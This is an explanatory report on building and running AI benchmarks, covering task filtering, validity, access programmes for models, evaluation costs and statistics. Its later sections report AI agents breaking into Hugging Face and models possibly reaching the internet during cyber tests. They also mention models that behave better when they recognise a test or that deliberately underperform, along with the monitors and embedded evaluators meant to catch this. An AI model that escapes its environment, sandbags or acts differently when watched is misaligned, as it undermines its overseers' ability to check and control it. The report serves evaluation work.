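### Keeping only the tasks a model failed

A low score at launch draws attention to a benchmark and leaves room for progress. Hoehing notes that a benchmark has to be difficult for the best current models if its builders want to publish at a conference. Dropping easy tasks also makes economic sense, because a task that every model solves adds to the cost of each test without helping to tell the models apart.

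The quickest way to get a low score is to run a strong model once on each task and keep only the tasks it fails (adversarial filtering). But a model can fail a task through bad luck. An example with 1,000 hypothetical tasks shows how much this matters.

| Chance of solving each task | Tasks | Failed once, so kept | Solved when the same model tries again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 25 | 23.8 |
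| 50% | 300 | 150 | 75.0 |
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 9.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 365 | 108.3 |

On the full set, the model would score about 64%. On the 365 tasks that remain, its launch score is 0% because the tasks it solved were removed. If someone runs the same model again, it solves about 108 of the 365, or 30%. A newspaper could report this as rapid progress although the model has not changed.

The comparison with other models is unfair too. Another model with exactly the same chance of solving each task would also score about 30%, because the tasks weren't selected for its failures, and so it would seem far better than the model used for filtering.

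The builder can reduce the problem by keeping only the tasks that the model fails three times in a row. About 209 tasks would remain, and the same model would score about 13% on them in a new run. This would take around 1,620 attempts instead of 1,000, since only the failed tasks need another try. More repeats would bring the score closer to 5%, the model's true success rate on the hardest tasks.

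Keeping only the tasks that models fail favours tasks with wrong answer keys, even when models get repeated attempts. Ríos links the high error rate in Humanity's Last Exam to its rule of accepting only questions that frontier models failed. A group that filters this way should check answers most carefully afterwards, when fewer tasks remain and a larger share of them are faulty.

shash42's main objection would remain even with perfect answer keys and unlimited attempts. Builders who filter know that a model failed the remaining tasks, but they may not know what makes them harder than the ones they threw out. The difference could be an unusual file format rather than the ability in the benchmark's title. He recommends finding that difference and asking whether it is what the benchmark should measure.

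The objection to filtering is stronger than the case for it, but it doesn't rule out hard benchmarks. A builder can choose tasks that should be hard for a specific reason, such as needing a longer search or more steps, and then check whether the model's failures fit that reason. It also helps to keep some easy tasks, because if a strong model suddenly fails them, the harness is probably faulty.

### What the score stands for

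A benchmark can have correct answers, a fair grader and no obvious shortcuts, and still measure something narrower than its title suggests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for this problem in 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. They started with 46,114 papers, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read the papers that remained.

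Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

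These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and it stops in 2024.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
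|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Gives a clear definition, but doesn't separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only that | Arithmetic slips can lower the score; the grader could accept an expression and calculate the result itself |
| Choose representative tasks | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions of questions |
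| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Has no secret questions, and models do worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Reports several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis at first, though other researchers later supplied one |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explains how it differs from older sets, but not how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

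Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning. A narrower title could solve this problem for many benchmarks. For example, a score on 300 precedents from one country's courts supports a claim about finding case law there, but not one about legal reasoning.

The choice of tasks can limit a claim in less obvious ways. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Good results on it therefore don't predict how well a model will handle large numbers. A group that borrows exam questions should look for similar conventions that made sense for human candidates.

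Error analysis is probably the most useful of the eight recommendations for a small group, because it needs only stored trajectories and someone who knows the subject. If the law faculty's agents mostly fail because they misread a ruling, the benchmark is measuring roughly what it should, but if they fail because the search tool times out, the low score reflects the tool. Bean and colleagues also suggest testing side skills separately, such as producing the required answer format, so the builder can tell how many failures come from weakness in those skills.

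### A release checklist

1. Have someone who didn't write the task solve it without seeing the answer. If that is too expensive for every task, do it for a random 50 and for all the tasks that every model failed.
2. Recheck the answer key wherever several strong models agree on a different answer.
3. Run the reference solution and an independent correct solution, which should both pass, and a fake agent that does nothing, which should fail.
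4. If a model does the grading, grade the same answers several times and compare a sample with a person's verdicts.
5. Remove later versions of the code and any copies of the answer, then read about 60 random trajectories.
6. Try to answer without the question or the image, and ask a coding agent to find shortcuts.
7. If you dropped tasks because a model solved them, name the model, give the number of attempts and tasks dropped, and report its score from a new run.
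8. Publish the error rate you found, the criteria behind it and an analysis of the models' failures.
9. Choose a title no broader than the tasks, and attach Bean and colleagues' checklist with a reason for each item you skipped.

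## Getting access to the models

To follow the release checklist, a group needs to be able to run its tasks on several models, repeatedly and with known settings. An ordinary paid account is enough for most benchmarks. Safety tests are harder to arrange because they often require a version of the model that the developer doesn't sell. The table lists the main ways to get access, from easiest to hardest.

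| Route | Who qualifies | What it gives | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid API | Anyone in a supported country | Released models with their usual safeguards | What a model can do without safeguards |
| Researcher credits | Researchers working on approved topics | About $1,000 of API use | The same, and results on long agent tasks that cost more |
| Free seats | Verified researchers, mostly in science and engineering | The developer's own apps for up to a year | Scores that others can compare, because the developer controls the app's instructions and tools |
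| Verification for sensitive fields | Vetted life-science professionals | Stronger models, or fewer blocks, for professional work | How the model treats ordinary users |
| Testing before release | Invited evaluators | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Dangers that arise earlier in development |
| Working inside a developer | A few selected organisations | Internal models, records and staff | Results that outsiders can repeat |

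### Paying for access, or asking for credits

A group can open a paid account and start testing the same day. New accounts have rate limits, which cap how much the group can send in a given time. OpenAI considers raising the limits on a free-tier account only after the user registers a payment card, even if research credits will cover the whole bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer researchers $1,000 in API credits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or work for a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and the credits arrive four to six weeks after the review. A group that just misses the September review would wait about four months for its credits. The credits expire after a year and stay with the institution named in the application, so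 a postdoc who changes university has to apply again.

Anthropic's programme is narrower, covering only AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't reply to people it turns down. The law faculty's benchmark of court rulings would be unlikely to qualify. It would have a better chance with OpenAI, whose list of topics includes robustness and the effects of AI on society.

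At a little under $2 per rollout, $1,000 pays for about 500 rollouts, or nearly two pilots like the law faculty's. Both programmes cover only models that anyone can pay to use, so the credits make testing cheaper but don't allow new kinds of tests.

### Free seats, and permission to use them

A seat is a subscription to a developer's own apps. In July 2026, OpenAI announced free seats for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists*, 2026). The terms have since changed. In the November round, researchers who applied individually could get three Plus seats for up to 12 months, one for themselves and two for collaborators (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Applicants must be faculty members or postdocs who have published in the past three years in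 one of seven fields, including biology, computer science and physics.

Anthropic's Claude Team plan for scientists offers a research group up to 25 seats for a year. Standard seats are free, and Premium seats, which allow five times the usage, cost $15 a month. The head of the group has to apply, and Anthropic reviews most applications within seven business days. Neither company lists law among its fields, so the law faculty would need a partner in computer science.

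Seats are a poor way to produce benchmark scores because an app gives the group little control over the settings. They are more useful for writing graders and looking for shortcuts. Neither company trains on data from these accounts by default, but Anthropic may use a conversation if someone submits feedback on it, so it is safer not to rate answers to held-out tasks.

Anthropic's seats also include API credits, which do allow controlled tests. Each Standard seat adds $20 a month and each Premium seat $100, up to $500 a month in total. Five Premium seats would cost a lab $900 a year and include up to $6,000 in API credits, six times the usual research award. Anthropic allows one plan per lab and forbids combining it with other credit programmes unless it states otherwise at sign-up, so a lab that already has research credits should ask first.

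A university may still have to approve an award before anyone can use it. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, calls the distance between receiving an award and being able to use it the authorization gap. She collected the public terms of 15 access programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria. Six were from AI developers, three from universities or a consortium, and one from a public agency. Nine of the ten stated who could apply. Six didn't say how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or outcomes.

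Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements that a researcher could not meet without the institution's help, but there were only three in the collection. The larger problem was that the terms of eight or nine programmes, depending on who was counting, did not clearly show that a researcher could start the intended work after the award without further action by the university.

She also documented her own case. Anthropic had awarded her a workspace with 25 seats, and her university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked whether supervised students could use the seats with public scientific data. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later she had received no substantive answer, and the university had still not replied when she published the paper.

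This is a small study by a single author, who took part in the case she describes. It covers one institution, which may be unusually slow. Language models helped classify the ten programmes in two separate passes, and the results matched for only five of them on whether an award led directly to use. The results matched for all ten on duration, so that count is more reliable. The study also describes the programmes at one point in time. Lavinda recorded no duration for OpenAI's seats in September, but the November terms include one.

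Other universities explain the process more clearly. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* explains to heads of research groups who qualifies, what the seats cost and how to apply. If a university has no such page, a group should write to its IT department before applying to the developer. OpenAI's 12 months begin when it sets up the researcher's account, and collaborators who join later get only the time that is left. A three-month delay in approving collaborators would use up a quarter of that period.

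### Blocked questions and blocked accounts

Even researchers with a valid account can't get useful answers to some questions. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could also help people do harm. Researchers in biology and chemistry had to use its Opus models instead. The company was working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to its stronger Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

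Anthropic also has a verification programme for life-science organisations. According to Lavinda's reading of its terms, approval lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk uses. Verification can allow researchers to run a biology benchmark, but the scores apply to a service that most people can't buy, and only another verified group can repeat the test.

Refusals can make a capable model look ignorant. If a model refuses 40 of 100 chemistry questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right, it scores 45% when refusals count as wrong answers and 75% when they are excluded. The 75% may be too high, since the refused questions could be the harder ones. A report should give both figures. It should also distinguish the model's own refusals from blocks by a classifier, a separate filter that checks prompts or answers, because a developer can change the classifier without changing the model.

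Safety researchers also risk losing access, because they may need to send thousands of prompts that look like attacks. Neither credit programme exempts them from the ordinary usage rules. Anthropic acts against any organisation whose share of violating prompts passes a threshold. It also advises research programmes with many members to share one account, so one project's attack prompts could make everyone lose access. OpenAI tells researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal.

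Anthropic describes two ways around this. Researchers who already work closely with one of its employees can ask that person to request an exemption, and people who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) can apply to a bug bounty programme. The exemption favours people with contacts at the company, which is a problem for independent research because critics are less likely to have such contacts.

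In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more general solution, asking developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. The 2026 terms of the two credit programmes include neither promise. An appeal is much weaker protection, because the developer that suspended the account also judges the appeal, and the researcher loses access in the meantime. Until the terms change, a group should describe its plan to the developer in writing before it sends any attack prompts, and save its results outside the account.

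Researchers can also lose access when a developer retires a model. Nobody outside the developer can then check an old result or run the model on a new benchmark. This would spoil projections like the law faculty's, which compares three models released over a year. Anthropic supports access to certain retired models in special cases, at standard prices and through a separate form. A group can't count on that, so it should run its oldest model first and keep every output. Others can use the stored outputs to correct the grading later, but not to try a better prompt.

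### Three levels of access

Papers often state that outsiders "had access" to a model without explaining what they could do with it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make this more precise by separating access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combining them into three levels.

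| Level | Access to the model | Tests it allows | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs before release; raw reasoning; versions without refusal training; filters on or off | Searching for dangerous abilities and jailbreaks; measuring what the filters stop | Topics in the training data, system prompt, claims about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
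| AL2, grey-box | Also probabilities of outputs, control over sampling, and fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's data) | More precise estimates; training the model to reveal hidden abilities | Also internal test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Also the model's internal calculations, and fine-tuning towards any goal | Looking for signs of deception inside the model; altering its internal state | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

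The probabilities in AL2 help evaluators detect rare answers. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers has a 13% chance of never seeing that option in 100 attempts (0.98^100), while one who can see the probabilities can read off the 2% from a single attempt. This works best for short, fixed answers, because a long dangerous answer could take many different forms.

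White-box access also lets an evaluator train a simple program to recognise the internal patterns that appear when a model gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly, then look for the same patterns during a safety test. Such methods could reveal a model that deliberately does badly on tests, which is very hard to detect from its answers alone. Deeper access makes it easier to copy the model or leak its design, but developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers.

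A university with an ordinary API account doesn't even have AL1 access. It gets the model after release, with safeguards on, so a low score on a dangerous task may only show that the safeguards worked. This matters little for a benchmark on furniture assembly or case law, but a group that tests for weapons knowledge should not claim to have found the limit of what a model can do.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, and the levels are meant to clarify what that means. The Code describes three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release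 a model depends on the test.

This mapping is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation and has no official status. They acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement, that meeting one of these standards may not be enough to comply, and that they could see only what companies had made public. As they read it, signatories to the Code should give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' reasoning, for monitoring after release. If developers accepted university groups for this work, those groups would gain something close to black-box access at AL1 without a release deadline to meet.

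A separate standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing. It also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses where relevant. Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the Code explains when each kind of access is necessary. AEF-1 is still a useful checklist to review before signing an agreement. Any group can also use the access levels to state in its paper which kinds of access it had.

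### Invited tests, and how they can stop

Developers choose who tests their unreleased models. Anthropic reserves them for a very small number of testing partners and excludes them from its credit programme. These partners often get little time to test. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests but not to design new ones.

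An invited evaluator can get much more access than a paying customer. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for the harness and answers to a questionnaire about risks. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Such a condition is a serious risk for a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the results.

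Earlier in the year, METR had tried a broader arrangement in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This let METR examine how the companies use AI agents before selling them.

Tests of a finished model can miss many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, long before there was a final version to test. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A model may also behave better if it recognises it is being tested. Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it gains from wider access, but the Hugging Face attack makes its argument hard to dismiss.

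Developers can also stop outside testing suddenly. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations and found transcripts suggesting that its models might have reached the internet. It halted all cyber evaluations the same day, IT Brief New Zealand reported, and planned tighter controls over outside test environments and broader monitoring. Anthropic later resumed external testing. The halt was a sensible response to models breaking into real organisations, but a pause of several weeks could end a project for a small group with one grant and one conference deadline. Having a version of the study that works with released or open-weight models would reduce that risk.

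### Evaluators inside the companies

The same incidents also widened access for a few organisations. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this.

A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and they don't normally see the design of the models. Anthropic can ask for redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, but it can't veto METR's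 conclusions. METR can tell the public if it thinks the redactions go too far.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with the consultancy Accenture, which it had earlier named as its first embedded evaluator. The Accenture arrangement is less convincing as independent oversight. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

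OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

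Critics argue that this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and in many cases approves the members of the team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism.

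Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the programme valuable but thinks the promise is unmet. This seems fair. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and of no white-box test of a closed model by outsiders. Transluce's six weeks come to 30 business days, Apollo's four months to more than 80, and Goodfire's work involves the models' internals. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report that.

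More access also means more material to analyze. When two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

None of the organisations the two companies have named is a university. That could change, since Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face and several organisations it has not named. But the conditions suit universities badly. Evaluators work on site for weeks or months under binding confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could be awkward for a department whose graduates hope to work at OpenAI. An academic could join an evaluator during a sabbatical. More realistically,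 a university group could build a test for deception or sabotage on public models and offer it to the evaluators, who could run it on models the group can't access.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

A group that downloads an open-weight model gets most of the technical access in AL3 without asking anyone. It can read the model's internal calculations, fine-tune it for any purpose and send it attack prompts without risking an account ban. The downloaded copy never changes, so another group can repeat the test years later. The group can also keep held-out tasks on its own computers. For these reasons, much of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open models.

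An open model's licence may still restrict some uses, and developers rarely publish the full training data or their internal test results. Hardware is the more common obstacle. The strongest open models are far too large for a desktop with four gaming GPUs, so a research group may have to rent hardware or choose a smaller model. The group can also pay a company to host the model, but it may then lose access to the model's internals.

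Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In the law faculty's pilot, models improved by 0.83 in log-odds every six months, or about 0.55 in four. At that rate, if the newest closed model solves 37% of the tasks, an open model four months behind would solve about 25%. That is close enough for finding faulty tasks, testing a grader or studying why models fail. However, the lag is an average and could be much longer in specialised subjects if developers of open models concentrate on coding.

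A four-month lag also means that open models may soon have the abilities that worried people in closed models, and anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. Open models are therefore worth testing in their own right, and a university can test them without the developer's permission.

Open models are a weaker substitute when the question concerns a particular product. A jailbreak that works on an open model may fail on Claude or ChatGPT, which have different training and additional filters, and a sign of deception inside one model may mean nothing in another. A group can develop its method on open models, where it can inspect the model's internals and repeat experiments, then run the parts that still work through a paid API. It should report the two sets of results separately, because only the second describes the closed model.

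## Running the tests and reporting them

A paid account lets a group run its benchmark, but the price of each rollout limits how many models it can test and how often. Prices vary so much that a group should run a few tasks and look at the bill before planning the whole study.

### What a run costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. Much of the variation in cost comes from the price of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. A rollout that reads 300,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $6.00 with Claude Opus 4.1 and about $0.04 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

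In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected the cost of each run on the leaderboard. The first four rows of the table give his median and highest figures, and Hugging Face estimated those in the other rows.

| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | 50 customer service tasks | $22 (highest $180) |
| GAIA | 165 tasks for a general assistant | $140 (highest $2,829) |
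| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 software repairs | $163 (highest $1,600) |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $276 (highest $1,610) |
| The Well | 80 training runs for one scientific model | About $2,400 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | About $9,500 |

PaperBench is expensive because each of its 20 papers takes about $400 in API fees, 12 hours on a GPU and $66 for a model to grade the result. With OpenAI's o1 as the grader, grading would cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice the API fees for the attempt.

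Most of these figures are for models from 2024 and 2025. A later figure, from ProgramBench, is about $5 per rollout. The cost of a test can rise even as token prices fall, because newer agents work for longer and use more tokens.

Spending more does not reliably raise the score. On Online Mind2Web, one agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and solved 42%. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. A table of scores should therefore have a column for cost.

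### A budget for 200 tasks

If 200 of the law faculty's tasks pass the checks and the group runs five models three times on each, it will need 3,000 rollouts. These would cost about $5,500 at the leaderboard's average cost per rollout, $15,000 at ProgramBench's, and $30,000 at $10 each.

One expensive model can account for most of the bill. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at a high reasoning setting. The law faculty's study needs 600 rollouts per model, which would cost $48 at the lower price and $19,200 at the higher one. The group could cap spending on each rollout, but it would have to report the cap, since an agent that reaches the cap may fail a task it could have finished.

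Researchers also need to budget for mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one scaffold's results from a large set of τ-bench runs they had already paid for, after an automated search of the logs showed that data had leaked into the scaffold. A preliminary trial of five models on five tasks takes only 25 rollouts, or about $46 at the average price, and one person can read all the trajectories in a day or two.

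Time can be a constraint too. If each rollout takes ten minutes, 3,000 of them take three weeks run one after another, or about a day with 20 running in parallel. The leaderboard's open-source harness can spread rollouts over hundreds of rented machines and tracks their cost. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that before they built the harness, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, so a small group is probably better off adapting an existing harness.

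### Smaller tests

Question-and-answer benchmarks offer the largest savings in compute. Perlitz and colleagues cut the compute needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models. Their method, Flash-HELM, gives every model a short test, then tests the top-ranked models more thoroughly. With open-weight models, a group can also get more information from each question by measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct text, instead of only marking its answer right or wrong. *Signal and Noise* found that such measures made small experiments more reliable, at least for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

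Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they have fewer tasks and each one needs a long rollout. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. It draws on item response theory, in which the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0475 when *p* is 5%, so the harder task gives about a fifth as much information.

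The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test roughly two to three times cheaper (Hugging Face puts the range at 2 to 3.5). Ndzomga compared several selection methods, and the best one for each test still ranked at least 90% of agent pairs correctly, even when the agents used scaffolds that had played no part in choosing the tasks. The methods were much worse at predicting full scores. The best method explained 54% of the variation in full scores when he split the agents at random, compared with 90% in the easiest test. A group can therefore use the filter to determine which agent is better, but should not present the result as a score on the full benchmark.

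A new benchmark has no earlier results to filter by, so *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) treats filtering separately from its 14 main strategies. The filter can also leave too few tasks, as on the scientific coding benchmark SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

The obvious alternative is to select tasks at random, but researchers disagree about how well this works. Ndzomga found that the rankings varied a lot from one random draw to the next. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which random selection worked well, especially for systems that had not been tested before. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a chosen set of 40 tasks needed 17% of the runs of a full evaluation, but any set of that size with the same number of tasks from each category preserved most of the ranking. A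 group with a new benchmark can start with a random set balanced by topic and switch to the filter once a few dozen agents have attempted every task.

A small test set that ranks models well can still miss the failures that matter most. *MemRiskBench* (2026), which tests agents for risky behaviour over long tasks, tried a reduced set that covered every type of risk, but that set detected only about a third of the high-risk models. Safety tests should therefore keep rare, serious cases even if nearly every model passes them.

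Researchers can save almost nothing when the test itself trains a model. The Well trains each design for 12 hours with five settings on 16 datasets, so dropping datasets would leave part of the question unanswered. PaperBench has a cheaper version, at about $4,200 instead of $9,500, but it doesn't run the agent's code, so it can't show whether the replication works.

Reusing someone else's results costs the least. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their rollouts, and the Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for results, with programs that convert them from HELM, Inspect and other harnesses. The law faculty could publish logs for its public tasks this way, but it should keep the logs of held-out tasks private because they would reveal the questions and many of the answers.

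### How much of a difference is chance?

Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistics to compare models, although the basic methods are simple. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains to readers with some training in statistics how to apply these methods to language models.

If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Suppose model A solves 43% of 200 tasks and model B solves 37%. Their standard errors are 3.5 and 3.4 percentage points, so the intervals run from about 36% to 50% for A and from about 30% to 44% for B.

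If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.5² + 3.4²), or 4.9 points. The interval for the six-point gap would run from −3.6 to 15.6 points, so the data would be compatible with B being the better model. But both models attempted the same 200 tasks, so the group can get a more precise answer.

| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
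| A solves the task | 62 | 24 |
| A fails | 12 | 102 |

The models agree on 164 tasks, which cancel out, so the gap comes entirely from the 24 tasks that only A solves and the 12 that only B solves. The standard error is now √(24 + 12 − (24 − 12)²/200) / 200, or 2.97 points, and the paired interval narrowly excludes zero, running from about 0.2 to 11.8 points.

A stricter calculation, the exact McNemar test, makes the result look less certain. If the models were equally good, each of the 36 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would happen about 6.5% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies a McNemar test to the tasks that an agent solves in every run. The law faculty should describe its six-point gap as weak evidence that A is better and publish the table's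 four numbers so readers can repeat the calculation.

Testing five models creates ten pairs to compare. If all five were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the study would produce an average of one false difference every two runs. The group can reduce this risk by choosing in advance the one or two comparisons that matter most.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can make a confidence interval too narrow. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of its runs, with a 95% interval from 43.1% to 49.4%. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks, keeping each task's 20 results together. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would have given an interval of about ±1 percentage point, less than a third of the correct width.

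The same numbers show that repeating runs adds little precision to an average score. With one run per task, the interval would have been about ±4.3 points. Twenty runs per task narrowed it to ±3.2 points but cost 20 times as much. A group that wants a more precise average should usually add more tasks, if it can write them, and use repeats to find out whether a model is consistent.

### Success on every run

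An agent that solves a task in some runs and fails it in others may be useful to a programmer, who can try again, but not to an airline that lets it change bookings. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, to measure this consistency. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, it estimates pass^k as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. It then averages the estimates over all tasks.

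If an agent succeeds in three of four runs, for example, the runs form six possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in three of those pairs. The estimated chance that two runs both succeed is therefore 50%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, but that method overestimates on average because the rate comes from only four runs.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks falls from about 60% on one run to 25% over eight. It labels the second figure pass@8, which normally means at least one success in eight runs, rather than pass^8, which means success in all eight. Papers confuse the two often enough that a group should state which one it means.

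The average score alone could not have predicted that all eight runs would succeed 25% of the time. If every task had a 60% chance of success, that would happen only 1.7% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A group therefore has to store the results for each task.

Newer models vary a lot in consistency. In the test with 507 business tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 58.3% on an average run and 46.9% on all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% at least once but only 17.6% every time. Astra ranked fifth by average score and second by consistency, so a buyer who compared only average scores might have chosen a less dependable model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Hugging Face quotes, found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

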